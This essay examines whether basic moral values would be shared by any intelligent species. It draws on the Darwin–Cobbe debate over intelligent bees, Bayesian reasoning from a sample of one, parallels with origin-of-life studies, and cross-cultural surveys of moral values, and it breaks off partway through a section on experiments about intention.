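# Are basic moral values universal or contingent? The problem of having only one intelligent species to study

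## The question and where it came from

Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether basic moral values are universal or contingent. A basic moral value is a general standard, such as fairness or care for kin, from which people derive more specific moral rules. Those rules differ between societies, but approval of helping relatives, returning favours and dividing goods fairly is very widespread. These values may be universal, meaning that any species that could reason and lived in groups would come to hold them. Or they may be contingent, held by people because humans live in families and raise their young slowly, in which case a species with another way of life would hold different ones.

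Biologists often approach such questions by comparing many species, but this question would require comparing intelligent species, and humans are the only known example. "Intelligent" here means having language, cumulative culture (knowledge and skills that each generation adds to) and the ability to state and dispute rules.

### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871, second edition 1874), Darwin tried to explain the human conscience from natural history alone. In *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, Hale (2021) reads the book as an attempt to show that natural selection could explain even the noblest parts of morality. Darwin's central proposition was that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would inevitably acquire a moral sense once its intellect was about as developed as a human's.

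Darwin reasoned that social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its group, feel some sympathy for the other members and do things for them. As its memory improves, it keeps recalling its past actions and comparing them. A desire such as hunger is strong but brief, and once satisfied it leaves only a faint impression, whereas the social instinct is always present. An animal that has satisfied its hunger at the expense of its group will therefore look back with dissatisfaction, and that feeling is the beginning of conscience. Language then allows the community to express its wishes, public opinion becomes a guide to conduct, and habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to public opinion. These steps do not determine which acts the social instincts will favour.

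Darwin denied that another highly intelligent social animal would acquire exactly the human moral sense. He compared the case to beauty, which various animals have some sense of, though they admire very different things. His extreme example was the hive, where female workers kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill their fertile daughters. If people grew up under precisely the same conditions, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He thought an intelligent bee would still have a conscience, an "inward monitor" that approved of one impulse over another. As Greg Priest explains, Darwin thought that any highly intelligent social species would create a moral code, but that its content would vary with the species' social and physical surroundings.

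Frances Power Cobbe (1822–1904), an Irish-born philosopher who campaigned for women's rights and against experiments on live animals, replied in April 1871 with the essay *Darwinism in Morals*. Stone reprints it with notes in *Frances Power Cobbe* (2022). Cobbe accepted that duties change with circumstances. In a world where nobody needed food there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no murder. She compared ethics to geometry. We can prove by geometry that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a particular field to find out whether it is such a triangle. Similarly, she thought, we know the principle of loving our neighbour by intuition, derive from it a duty to relieve suffering by reflection, and learn what a given neighbour needs from experience.

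Cobbe thought the bees were a different case because the principle itself had changed. Benevolence, however broadly interpreted, could not include the workers' killing of the drones. People had believed that conscience, like a compass needle, pointed to one true pole however much it wavered. On Darwin's account, Cobbe wrote, it "may swing all round the circle of crimes and virtues" and deserve equal trust wherever it stops. Right and wrong would then exist only in human minds.

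She also argued from history. Many peoples had killed their old people or their infant daughters for thousands of years because they found it useful, but she knew of none that had come to regard the killing as a moral obligation. If usefulness had never turned into duty among humans, she saw no reason to suppose that it would among bees. Her evidence was thin, since it came from Victorian reports about distant peoples. In an essay of 1874, also in Stone's edition, Cobbe herself cited ancient authors who said that the Massagetae thought it the happiest of deaths to be killed and eaten by one's relatives, and that the Sardinians clubbed their aged fathers to give them an honourable release. Those reports may be unreliable too, but they come close to contradicting her claim.

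Darwin first answered in private, in a letter to John Morley of 14 April 1871. He thanked Morley for his review of the book in the *Pall Mall Gazette* and contrasted it with Cobbe's essay. Among the bees, he wrote, "the great principle of acting for the good of all the members" of the community would still have prevailed. Emma Darwin made the same point on her husband's behalf in a letter to Cobbe, which the correspondence's editors assign to the same day.

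Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian philosopher (one who judges acts by the happiness they produce), reviewed Cobbe's collected essays the following year. According to Stone, Sidgwick thought she had misread Darwin, who was making only the harmless claim that different acts promote the general happiness in different circumstances. But Sidgwick also said that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution" of the hive's population problem. This suggests that an intelligent species need not keep the rules that come from its instincts, because its members can notice the harm a rule does and look for a better one.

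In his second edition, Darwin doubted Sidgwick's prediction. He argued that humans had also faced a population problem and, judging by "many or most savages", had solved it by female infanticide, polyandry (the marriage of one woman to several men) and promiscuity. He saw no reason to expect more of the bee. His answer has some force because he tested Sidgwick's hope against the only intelligent species available. But Sidgwick could have replied that many societies later came to condemn infanticide, which is roughly what he had predicted for the bee.

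Darwin replied to Cobbe in the same note that the bee's instincts had arisen for the good of the community. Lillehammer argues in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that if serving the community is what makes the bees' rule acceptable, and infanticide served some human communities, then Darwin has to approve of infanticide as well, and it is far from clear that he would have wanted to. Darwin had not explained when a change in circumstances justifies a change in moral belief and when it merely causes one. In *Agnostic morality* (1883), Cobbe recalled telling Darwin that his doctrine would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind", and said she was more convinced than ever that it would.

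This exchange produced two positions. The universalist position is that some basic values would appear in any intelligent species. Cobbe held it because she believed in a moral law that was the same for every intelligence. Sidgwick's remark suggests another possible reason, that careful reasoning might lead different species towards similar rules. The other position is that values are contingent, meaning that an intelligent species could have lacked them if its biology or history had been different. Darwin accepted part of each position, since he thought the duty to spare one's brother was contingent but the duty to serve one's community was universal among social animals with a conscience.

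His example also leaves unclear what would have to change for moral values to differ because, as Lillehammer notes, Darwin did not separate circumstances outside the individual from those inside. Human infants raised in a hive-like society would still have human brains and feelings, and might well rebel, but a lineage that had reproduced like bees for millions of years would be another kind of animal. The first case involves a different history and upbringing, and the second a different biology. A value could be contingent on one but not the other.

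### Three meanings of "universal"

Cobbe defended a claim about what is right, while Darwin made one about what bees would believe. The word "universal" can apply to both kinds of claim, and also to the much more modest observation that all human societies agree on something. The table separates these claims, using promise-keeping as an example.

| Term | The claim about promise-keeping | What would count against it |
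|---|---|---|
| Human universal | All or nearly all human societies value it | A fair number of human societies that do not |
| Cross-species universal | All or nearly all intelligent species would value it, whatever their ancestry | A fair number of intelligent species, of separate ancestry, that do not |
| Binding universal | Every rational being ought to keep its promises, whether or not it does | An argument that some rational beings have no such duty |

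Even if every human society values promise-keeping, the value might not be universal across intelligent species. Intelligent animals that live in colonies of sisters might understand what a promise is and make agreements with one another, yet see nothing wrong with breaking an agreement whenever the colony would gain by it. A single species like this would be an exception. If half of all intelligent species were like this, promise-keeping would be fairly common but not universal.

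Suppose every intelligent species values keeping promises, because individuals who break their word soon run out of partners. That would not settle whether everyone ought to keep them. A being that could profit by secretly breaking a promise may still ask what is wrong with doing so, and the rule's popularity does not answer that question. Sidgwick (1876) made a related point about origins in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice*. He argued that if evolution is true, all the moral principles people have ever held, including those that contradict each other, developed out of something earlier, so the fact that a principle developed cannot show whether it is true. He added that this fact gives no reason to distrust moral judgement in particular, since every other mental faculty developed too, and people grasped the truths of higher mathematics long after they had acquired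 a conscience.

Conversely, a duty to keep promises could bind every rational being even if most species ignored it. So an intelligent bee that killed its brother with an easy conscience would not, by itself, refute Cobbe, who could say that the bee was mistaken. The example troubled her because she relied on conscience to know the moral law, and a conscience that could so easily have approved of different acts looks like a poor guide. *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (Hopster, 2018) describes how philosophers still use this kind of contingency to argue against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels.

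### How abstractly to describe a value

Even with the three claims separated, the answer depends on how one words the value, because the same behaviour can be described in different ways. Humans commonly accept the rule "do not kill your brother", but Darwin's intelligent bees would reject it. "Care for your kin" is harder to place, since worker bees rear their sisters and kill their brothers. "Act for the good of your community" and "cooperate" fit both species.

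This explains why Darwin and Cobbe could draw opposite conclusions from the same example. Both allowed a fixed principle whose application varies. Cobbe's principle was benevolence towards one's neighbour, which presumably covers drones, so in her terms the basic value disappears among the bees. Darwin's was the good of the community, which may well be better off without drones, so in his terms the bees are evidence that a basic value would survive an enormous change in a species' way of life.

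Anyone can make a value look universal or contingent by choosing how to describe it after seeing the evidence. A general description fits more species because it rules out less conduct. Any animal living in an organised group cooperates, so finding that all intelligent social species cooperate would add little to the fact that they are social. A rule as detailed as one people's law of inheritance will almost certainly be missing somewhere, but its absence is no evidence about whether fairness is contingent.

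It helps to settle the wording of a proposed universal value before looking at the cases, and to choose wording that excludes some way of living that a workable society could adopt. "Cooperate" fails this test. "Keep an agreement even when your group would gain by breaking it" passes, because the colony of sisters imagined above could get along without it. "Act for the good of your community" passes only in part. It excludes plain selfishness but leaves open who belongs to the community and how much the group may take from one member to benefit the rest. Darwin observed that the social feelings of animals extend only to their own group, not to the whole species. Two species could both accept this value and still disagree about how to treat strangers, the sick and surplus brothers, and such questions make up much of what people argue about in morality.

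### Why humanity counts as one case

Without a second intelligent species to study, we can still compare human societies, but how much evidence their agreement provides depends on whether they arrived at their values separately. Biologists draw a similar distinction between homology and convergent evolution. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. The bones of a human arm correspond to those of a bat's wing because both descend from the forelimb of an early mammal. Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Birds and bats both fly, but their last common ancestor did not, so flight evolved at least twice.

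Each separate origin of a convergent trait counts as a case, and several cases suggest that similar conditions tend to produce similar results. A homologous trait arose once and was inherited, so it counts once, however many descendants have it. The count also depends on how the trait is described. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings, so a biologist has to say which description they are using before counting.

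All living human societies descend from one ancestral population. Darwin argued for this in a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces. He reasoned that human groups share so many trivial bodily details and quirks of mind that they must have inherited them from a common ancestor. Two lineages under similar pressures might each evolve the same useful trait, but they are very unlikely to match in a long list of trivial ones. Darwin added that this ancestor "would probably deserve to rank as man". If so, the feelings on which moral life depends may well have been in place before the different peoples separated.

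A thousand societies that all praise care for kin may therefore have inherited that value from a common ancestor, in which case they count as a single case. Some moral rules and institutions are surely younger than that ancestor, and several peoples may have invented the same one without contact. A historian can treat those inventions as separate cases. But the inventors all had the same kind of brain, the same long childhood and the same dependence on other people, so their agreement shows what humans tend to arrive at independently. For the question of whether other intelligent species would share these values, humanity is still one case. A second would have to come from a species that acquired language and moral codes without inheriting them from the ancestors of humans.

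## What can be inferred from one intelligent species

One case is some evidence, and we can use probability theory to measure how much. Let V be a value, such as keeping promises to strangers, and let p be the share of intelligent species that hold it. V is a cross-species universal if p is close to 1. Nobody knows p, so we use Bayesian inference: we start with a belief about how likely each possible figure is, called the prior, and revise it after looking at humans to get the posterior.

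### A worked example

A uniform prior treats every figure for p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the mean is 1/2 and the chance that p exceeds 0.9 is 10%. Suppose we draw one intelligent species at random and find that it holds V. If the true share is p, a random species has probability p of holding V, so we multiply the prior at each figure by p, which reduces it most near 0. After rescaling to make the total probability 1, the posterior density is 2p, a straight line.

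The mean rises to 2/3, and the chance that p exceeds 1/2 rises from 50% to 75%. The chance that p exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the area under the line to the right of 0.9. So after one favourable case there is still an 81% chance that at least a tenth of intelligent species lack V.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) works through the same calculation with countries. Alice has spent her whole life in a jail cell and knows she was born in Wales, but she doesn't know whether Wales or the United States has more people. Her birthplace is some evidence that Wales does, and with a uniform prior she should raise the probability of this from 1/2 to 3/4. Her reasoning is sound even though the United States has more people, because a sample of one will sometimes favour the wrong answer.

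Each further species that holds V multiplies the curve by p again. After n such species and no exceptions, the chance that p exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. This first passes 95% at n = 28, which means humans and 27 other species of separate ancestry. If one species turned out to lack V, we would need 45 species in total.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. The table compares the uniform prior with three others. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice among statisticians, puts extra weight near 0 and 1. The sceptical prior, with height 9(1 − p)⁸, suits someone who expects any given value to be rare. Under the all-or-nothing prior, p is either 0.95 or 0.05, with equal odds.

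| Prior | Mean before | Mean after one favourable species | Chance that p exceeds 0.9 after one | Favourable species in a row needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.67 | 19% | 28 |
| Jeffreys | 0.50 | 0.75 | 40% | 18 |
| Sceptical | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 in 110 million | 133 |
| All or nothing | 0.50 | 0.91 | 95% | 1 |

Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, finds a similar sensitivity to the choice of prior in the search for life on other planets. An ideal survey that found no sign of life would have to examine at least 9 planets with a uniform prior, or at least 32 with the Jeffreys prior, before the odds reached 10 to 1 that life had produced no such sign on any of them. Both priors look neutral, and neither is obviously the right one.

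The last row of the table shows when a single case can be enough. A physicist who measures the charge of one electron can expect every other electron to have the same charge, because there are already strong reasons to think electrons do not vary. Someone who believed that intelligent species varied as little as electrons could learn nearly everything from humans, but that belief would need support from something other than the human case.

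### When the observation was certain in advance

The calculation assumed that we chose V first and looked at humans afterwards. In practice, people usually start with things that humans value and then ask whether other species would value them too. If we picked V because humans hold it, we were certain to find it in humans whatever the true p. We then multiply the prior by 1 for every possible p, so the posterior is the same as the prior and we have learned nothing about p from the human case.

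If each intelligent species held fifty values drawn at random from a thousand conceivable ones, the expected share of species holding any given value would be 5%. A human philosopher who counted humanity as one favourable case for each of the fifty human values would estimate, by Laplace's rule of succession, that two-thirds of intelligent species hold each one. A philosopher of another species would reach the same estimate for a different list, and on average the two lists would share only two or three values.

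Biology has a version of this difficulty. In *Universal Biology*, the philosopher Carlos Mariscal (2014) discusses the biologist Ernst Mayr's argument that we should presume biological generalisations are universal because they cover all the life we have been able to examine. Mariscal sees a problem with this if biologists formed their theories to fit that same evidence. A theory gets little support from facts it was designed to fit. Someone could reduce the problem for values by deriving a list of candidate values from a general theory of social life and only then checking which ones humans hold. This would only partly help, because the theorist would be human and already know what humans care about.

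An observation selection effect is a different problem, which comes from limits on who can make the observation, whatever they choose to study. Suppose that no species could develop language unless its members already valued honesty. Every species able to ask about honesty would then find honesty among its own members, even if it were very rare among social animals, so the species could not conclude from its own case that evolution often produces honest animals.

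In this example, though, honesty would be a cross-species universal, since no intelligent species could lack it. The selection effect distorts estimates of how often evolution produces a value, but it need not distort p, which is a share of intelligent species only. p is still hard to estimate because a species cannot tell from its own case alone whether intelligence requires a value or the species merely happens to have it. Humans value honesty and enjoy music, for example, but they cannot tell from this whether either was necessary.

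The estimate of p is biased if only some intelligent species ask whether their values are universal. A species that punished anyone who doubted its customs might have language and technology and yet never ask. The species that did ask would be unusually tolerant of dispute, and would tend to overestimate how common that tolerance was among intelligent species.

We also have to specify what we are drawing at random. Brewer and colleagues multiply two probabilities. The chance that someone exactly like Alice exists is proportional to the number of people in her group, N₁. The chance of being that person is 1/N, where N is the total population. The product is proportional to N₁/N, her group's share of the population. Because the total matters only through this share, Alice's existence in itself favours a larger share for her group but not a larger total population.

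But N₁/N is a share of individuals, whereas p is a share of species. Suppose that half of all intelligent species hold V and that cooperation has made their populations ten times as large as those of the other species. A random individual would then have a ten in eleven chance of belonging to a species that holds V, even though half of all species lack it. Philosophers call the question of which population to use the reference class problem. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice does not affect the substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough, but it still matters whether the evidence concerns the share of individuals or the share of species.

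### The comparison with the origin of life

Astronomers who want to know how common life is also have only one case to study, and they have examined this problem in more detail. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, points out that our presence on Earth is as consistent with life being extremely rare as with it being common. We would find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life even if there were only one.

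Astronomers also have evidence of when life began. Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago, and the oldest fossils are 3.7 billion years old. This early start may be weaker evidence that life begins easily than it seems. If intelligence usually takes around four billion years to evolve, and a planet like Earth stays habitable for only five or six billion, then only planets where life began early will ever have observers. Kipping (2020) explains this in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*. After allowing for it, he found that the fossils still favoured a fast origin of life over a slow one by a factor of at least 2.8.

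*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) repeats the calculation with newer dates. When life begins early enough, the minimum odds in favour of a fast origin are T/(2t), where T is how long Earth can support life and t is the time before the first evidence of life. With T at 5.3 billion years, the fossils (t = 0.7) give odds of about 4 to 1. Carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago (t = 0.3) give about 9 to 1. A recent study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago (t = 0.2), which raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. Kipping warns that this date may not survive scrutiny, and that conditions like Earth's may be rare.

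Odds of this kind show how far to move from a prior, so the conclusion still depends on the prior. Someone who began with even odds between a fast and a slow origin would now be about 93% confident in a fast one, while someone who began at 1 to 1,000 would be just over 1% confident. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that their estimate of how probable the origin of life is depended mainly on the choice of prior. They concluded that evidence of a second, independent origin would be much stronger than the evidence from life's early start on Earth. Unlike Kipping's later method, their analysis treated the time needed for intelligence to evolve as fixed, but Brewer and colleagues also conclude that the early start does not rule out pessimistic views.

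We have less evidence about the origin of moral values than about the origin of life. Nobody knows when the ancestors of humans first cared about fairness, and we know of no deadline by which they had to start. The work on life's origin shows that the details of a single case can tell us more than the fact that it happened, if we can measure them and correct for selection effects. Without such measurements for values, we mostly know only that humans hold them.

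### Typicality and the bundling fallacy

A different approach is to assume that humans are probably typical. Copernicus argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and later astronomers found that the Sun is an ordinary star in an unremarkable part of its galaxy. The Copernican principle, a generalisation from these discoveries, is that we should expect our situation to be ordinary and distrust theories that give humans a special place. Applied to morality, it would suggest that other intelligent species have values much like ours.

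The philosopher Rachell Powell explained on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* why she thinks generalizing from a single case works well in physics and poorly in biology. The same physical laws hold here and in distant galaxies, so a measurement made on Earth applies elsewhere. Biology has no comparable laws about which traits will evolve. Under the principle of natural selection, better adapted organisms tend to leave more offspring, but the principle does not specify which traits make an organism better adapted. Intelligence helps in some environments, while in others an animal does well by being stupid and grazing on easy food. No trait is best everywhere, so its presence in one lineage is a poor guide to what will evolve in another.

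Accidents also affect the course of evolution. Powell cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that if the history of life ran again from a slightly different beginning, the outcome would be very different. Mammals, for instance, spread into many ways of life only after a mass extinction had removed most of the dinosaurs. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we have found no sign of other civilisations if intelligent life is common. Given the role of accidents, several leading evolutionary biologists of the twentieth century saw little mystery in it, since the puzzle arises only if one expects Earth's history to be typical.

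Powell thinks cumulative culture in particular may be very rare. By her account, humans had language, morality and close cooperation for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years before their culture began to accumulate, and for 99% of their existence they had no more ecological impact than other social carnivores. The dates are uncertain, and the late start is evidence from only one lineage. If she is right, few species are intelligent in the sense used here, so another 27 would be harder to find, though this would not tell us what those few species value.

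Carroll added that the principle sounds humble but rests on a large assumption, because calling yourself a typical observer assumes that typical observers are like you. Powell agreed. The human case still has some value despite her objections. The calculation with a uniform prior already treats humans as a random draw, and it gives an expected share of 2/3. Her objections count against the much stronger assumption in the last row of the table, that intelligent species hardly vary.

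Some human traits may be typical of intelligent species, but expecting all of them to occur together is a mistake that Powell calls the bundling fallacy. Science fiction often gives aliens a human body along with human intelligence. The aliens in the film *Arrival* have bodies like those of an octopus or a cuttlefish, and Powell regards this as the same error with a different animal. Every species has some traits that might evolve again in many places and others left by its particular history, and people tend to project both kinds onto aliens.

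Human morality has several components, including care for children, fairness, loyalty to friends, shame and respect for the dead. Suppose there were ten such components, each present in 80% of intelligent species and independent of the others. Only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of intelligent species would have all ten. If several components had a common cause, such as a long childhood, they would occur together more often. We cannot tell from humans alone which components are connected, because humans have all of them.

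A single value may also need to be separated into a practice and the feeling that motivates it. Powell notes that Neanderthals buried their dead and that many social insects do too, presumably without any belief in the supernatural. Burial may have evolved in both because corpses spread disease. If so, disposing of the dead might be widespread among social species, while reverence for the dead could be the way one lineage came to do it. Evidence that the practice is useful to all social species would therefore not show that they all share the feeling.

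### Judging a claim by the reasons for it

In his chapter in Dick (2015), *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth*, Mariscal treats the sample of one as a reason to be cautious but not to give up. He describes how naturalists could regard different kinds of organism as separate examples of life while they believed that living things regularly arose from lifeless matter. Louis Pasteur's work made that belief hard to maintain, and Darwin's theory traced species back to common ancestors, which left biology with only one example.

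Mariscal proposes judging each generalisation by the reasons for believing it. Some reasons come from mathematics, physics and chemistry, or the principles of evolution. Others depend on a planet's initial state, later accidents of history, or conditions that happen to hold at the same time. A claim can apply no more widely than the least general reason behind it.

He illustrates this with two claims about heredity. The first is that all life uses the same genetic code, the system by which cells translate genes into proteins. Francis Crick explained the code's persistence by common ancestry and by the harm that any change would do, since it would alter many proteins at once. This explains why life on Earth kept its code, but it gives no reason to expect the same one on another planet. The second claim is that hereditary information has to be digital, meaning that it is made of distinct units.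 Without such units, errors would build up with each copy, as they do in a photocopy of a photocopy, until the information was useless. That reason applies to any life that must copy its traits faithfully over many generations.

We can sort moral values in the same way. Humans may value care for their own children because human infants are helpless for years. That explanation would not apply to a species whose young fend for themselves from birth. Humans may also value keeping agreements because those who break them lose their partners, and this explanation would apply to any species whose members deal with each other repeatedly and can refuse to deal with cheats. If both explanations are right, keeping agreements is the better candidate for a universal value. But they may be wrong, since it is easy to invent a plausible story about one species.

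The philosopher Carol Cleland has a more general objection, which Mariscal discusses. A scientist who had to work out the essential features of mammals by studying only zebras might ignore mammary glands, because only half of zebras have them, and conclude that all mammals have hooves or stripes. Mariscal replies that mammals form a group only because of their shared ancestry, so there is no reason to expect general principles to pick them out. The scientist could still infer that similar creatures under similar ecological pressures would have similar adaptations, whether or not they were mammals.

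His reply shows that reasoning from causes can succeed even when reasoning from resemblance fails. But the scientist has to know the causes, and Cleland's example shows how easily someone with a single case can misjudge which features matter. The risk is greater with values, because the function of a zebra's legs is much clearer than the reason humans care about fairness.

### Conditional claims

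The claims that survive this kind of scrutiny tend to be conditional. In *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, Sober (1997) explains their logic while replying to the philosopher John Beatty, who held that every distinctively biological generalisation describes a contingent outcome of evolution. One of Beatty's examples was Mendel's rule that each of an organism's two copies of a gene goes into half of its eggs or sperm. Some genes break the rule, and evolution could have produced a different ratio.

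Sober agrees that the rule is contingent. But if some set of earlier conditions caused the rule to hold, then a second generalisation is also true: whenever those conditions obtain, the rule will hold afterwards. Unlike the rule, this generalisation would be true even on a planet where the conditions never occurred. The corresponding claim about values is that if conditions C hold, then V evolves, or usually evolves. Darwin's proposition about the moral sense already had this form, so a species without strong social instincts would not be a counterexample to it.

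According to Mariscal, the philosopher Sandra Mitchell replied that Sober had underestimated how radical Beatty's thesis was. Beatty thought that evolution could lead to different outcomes from the same starting point under the same pressures. If he is right, value V may fail to evolve even where condition C holds, and we can say only how probable V is given C. Sober allows for such claims, but they are useful only if the probability is reasonably high.

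We also can't infer how common V is from a true conditional alone. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, object that if the conditions in the "if" clause are very unlikely, the outcome will be rare, however reliably it follows from them. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than twenty times, but we can infer little from that about planets without beetles. Suppose V evolves in 95% of intelligent species with C and 5% of those without, and only a tenth of intelligent species have C. Then p, as used in the earlier example, is (0.1 × 0.95) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.14, or 14%.

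Powell and Mariscal distinguish two kinds of contingency. An outcome is merely contingent if it depends on an event that might not have happened, even if that event was very likely. It is radically contingent if it depends on events that would be unlikely to recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. For example, promise-keeping might be merely contingent because it depends on individuals being able to recognise one another, yet still be nearly universal if most intelligent species have that ability.

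Conditional claims can also become trivial. If C included every fact about human bodies and history, it would be correct but uninformative to predict that any species meeting C would have human values. To be useful, C has to be a short list of conditions that a very different species could meet. We cannot learn from humans alone what belongs on the list, because we have no intelligent species without C to compare them with. Kipping recommends such a comparison in the search for life, where unknown chemical processes may imitate signs of life. It would divide planets into two groups that should differ in how often they have life but not in how often they give false signals. A difference in how often signals appear in the two groups would then be evidence of life, even if nobody understood the false signals. For values, support for a conditional claim has to come from models or other animals.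 Repeated evolution is especially helpful because observers need a trait to have evolved only once, in their own ancestry, so selection effects do not explain its other origins.

### What one case proves

A single case can prove that something is possible, without a prior or a random sample. Humans show that natural selection can produce an intelligent species that cares for kin, returns favours and divides things fairly. They also show that evolution can produce a creature that cares about treating strangers fairly, which would be true even if humans were the only such creature in the universe.

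One case can also refute a claim about all intelligent species. Most humans would be horrified by a duty to kill their brothers, so an intelligent species can lack the morality of Darwin's hive. To prove in the same way that an intelligent species can lack fairness, we would need to find one that does.

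## Evidence from human societies and their histories

John Locke wrote in 1690 that one could hardly name a moral rule that some whole society did not slight or condemn. David Hume thought that people of all nations and ages had admired justice, courage and friendship. Neither had much evidence, but anthropologists have since described hundreds of societies in detail, and researchers can search those descriptions for counterexamples.

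### Seven values in sixty societies

The best-known search for universal moral values is by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* They began with morality-as-cooperation, the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life. Using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each individual's result depends on what others do, they listed seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They predicted that people everywhere would regard all seven as morally good.

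They tested the prediction on 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies (descriptions of a society, usually by someone who has lived in it). The societies formed a random sample within each region of the world, and the archive had at least 1,200 pages on each. A search for passages about ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Coders read each paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They recorded 962 such judgements, and in 961 of them the paragraph presented the behaviour as good.

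The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they considered stealing openly admirable because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property. Curry and colleagues concluded that admiration for dominance had outweighed respect for property in this case.

The survey found an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society, and it found fairness in only 9 of the 60. Thin records probably explain much of this, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the values (the correlation was 0.43). But these gaps mean that the case for universality rests mainly on the lack of counterexamples.

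In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the survey to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family and "ownership" for property, and measured how many of the words in each paragraph came from each list. They then used the original sixty societies to work out which of these scores predicted the human coders' decisions.

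| Value | Human coders, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (the program also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The program's labels matched the human coders' about 80% of the time, but labelling every paragraph "no" would have matched more often, because most paragraphs have nothing to do with any given value. The coders had found 138 paragraphs about family values, while the program flagged 579, of which 469 were false alarms. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overcounts by a similar amount in both groups of societies, so the true figures for the 196 new societies should be close to those for the original sixty. That is a reasonable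 guess, but a word count gives the same score to "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad", so the evidence that people approve of these behaviours still comes from the original sixty.

The same team also read some of the passages themselves and found apparent counterexamples. Bedouin, Pashtun and Greek shepherds admired certain daring thefts. One ethnographer of the Navajo denied that they felt any moral obligation to return a gift, although another had described them as strict about repaying debts. The !Kung San of southern Africa did not value fighting or have an ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and their heroes were healers. Alfano and colleagues think such cases show values competing with each other. This is plausible for the thefts, which people admired for the courage they required. It is less convincing for the !Kung, because the ethnographer described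 a missing ideal rather than one that something else had outweighed.

### How much depends on the coding

Most of the categories in the survey were broad, which makes the values look more universal. Helping one's group included adopting local conventions, so a society could qualify by praising people who followed its customs, whatever they were. Reciprocity included both taking revenge and forgiving those who apologise, so two societies could give an injured man opposite advice and both count as valuing reciprocity. Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies differed considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A society that punished the theft of slaves and one that had abolished slavery would both count as respecting property.

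Curry and colleagues defined fairness much more narrowly than the other values, counting only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. An independent coder who did not know the hypothesis had also counted ordinary sharing, and initial agreement on fairness was poor (0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The coders settled their differences by discussion. Curry and colleagues accept that the other values would also have been found less often if they had been defined more narrowly.

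They reply that the theory predicts that societies facing different problems will rank the same values differently, not that all societies will have identical moral codes. This matched their impression of the ethnographies, in which some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. Alfano and colleagues compare moral rules to eating utensils, which vary from place to place but serve the same purpose. This is a fair defence of a theory about what morality is for, but two societies whose rules have the same function can still disagree about what a person should do, as humans and Darwin's bees would.

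The survey's critics also asked what could count against the theory. In a comment published with the survey, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentioned utilitarians who deny that kinship matters morally and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues answered that these people are outliers, since they had looked for societies with such views and found none. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban offered the Indian ban on killing cows as a rule that has nothing to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that Hindus may regard the cow as family, or treat the ban as a mark of group identity. With explanations this flexible, it is hard to think of a rule that the theory could not accommodate.

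A study that looks only for seven values will also miss any others. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting disgust, which many people treat as morally important. Researchers could avoid this problem by starting from what people condemn. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether existing theories cover the moral concerns of non-Western societies, so it tries this approach with traditional lists of acts thought to bring divine punishment.

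### Experiments on intention and sharing

Ethnographers choose what to write down, so some researchers have instead put the same questions to people in several societies. *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) examines whether people judge a harmful act less severely when it was an accident. Western law and philosophy treat the distinction between accidental and intentional harm as basic. The team worked in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, and in two Western ones. Participants heard short stories about theft, poisoning, bodily harm and breaches of food taboos, then rated how bad the act was, what others would think of the person who did it, and whether that person deserved punishment.

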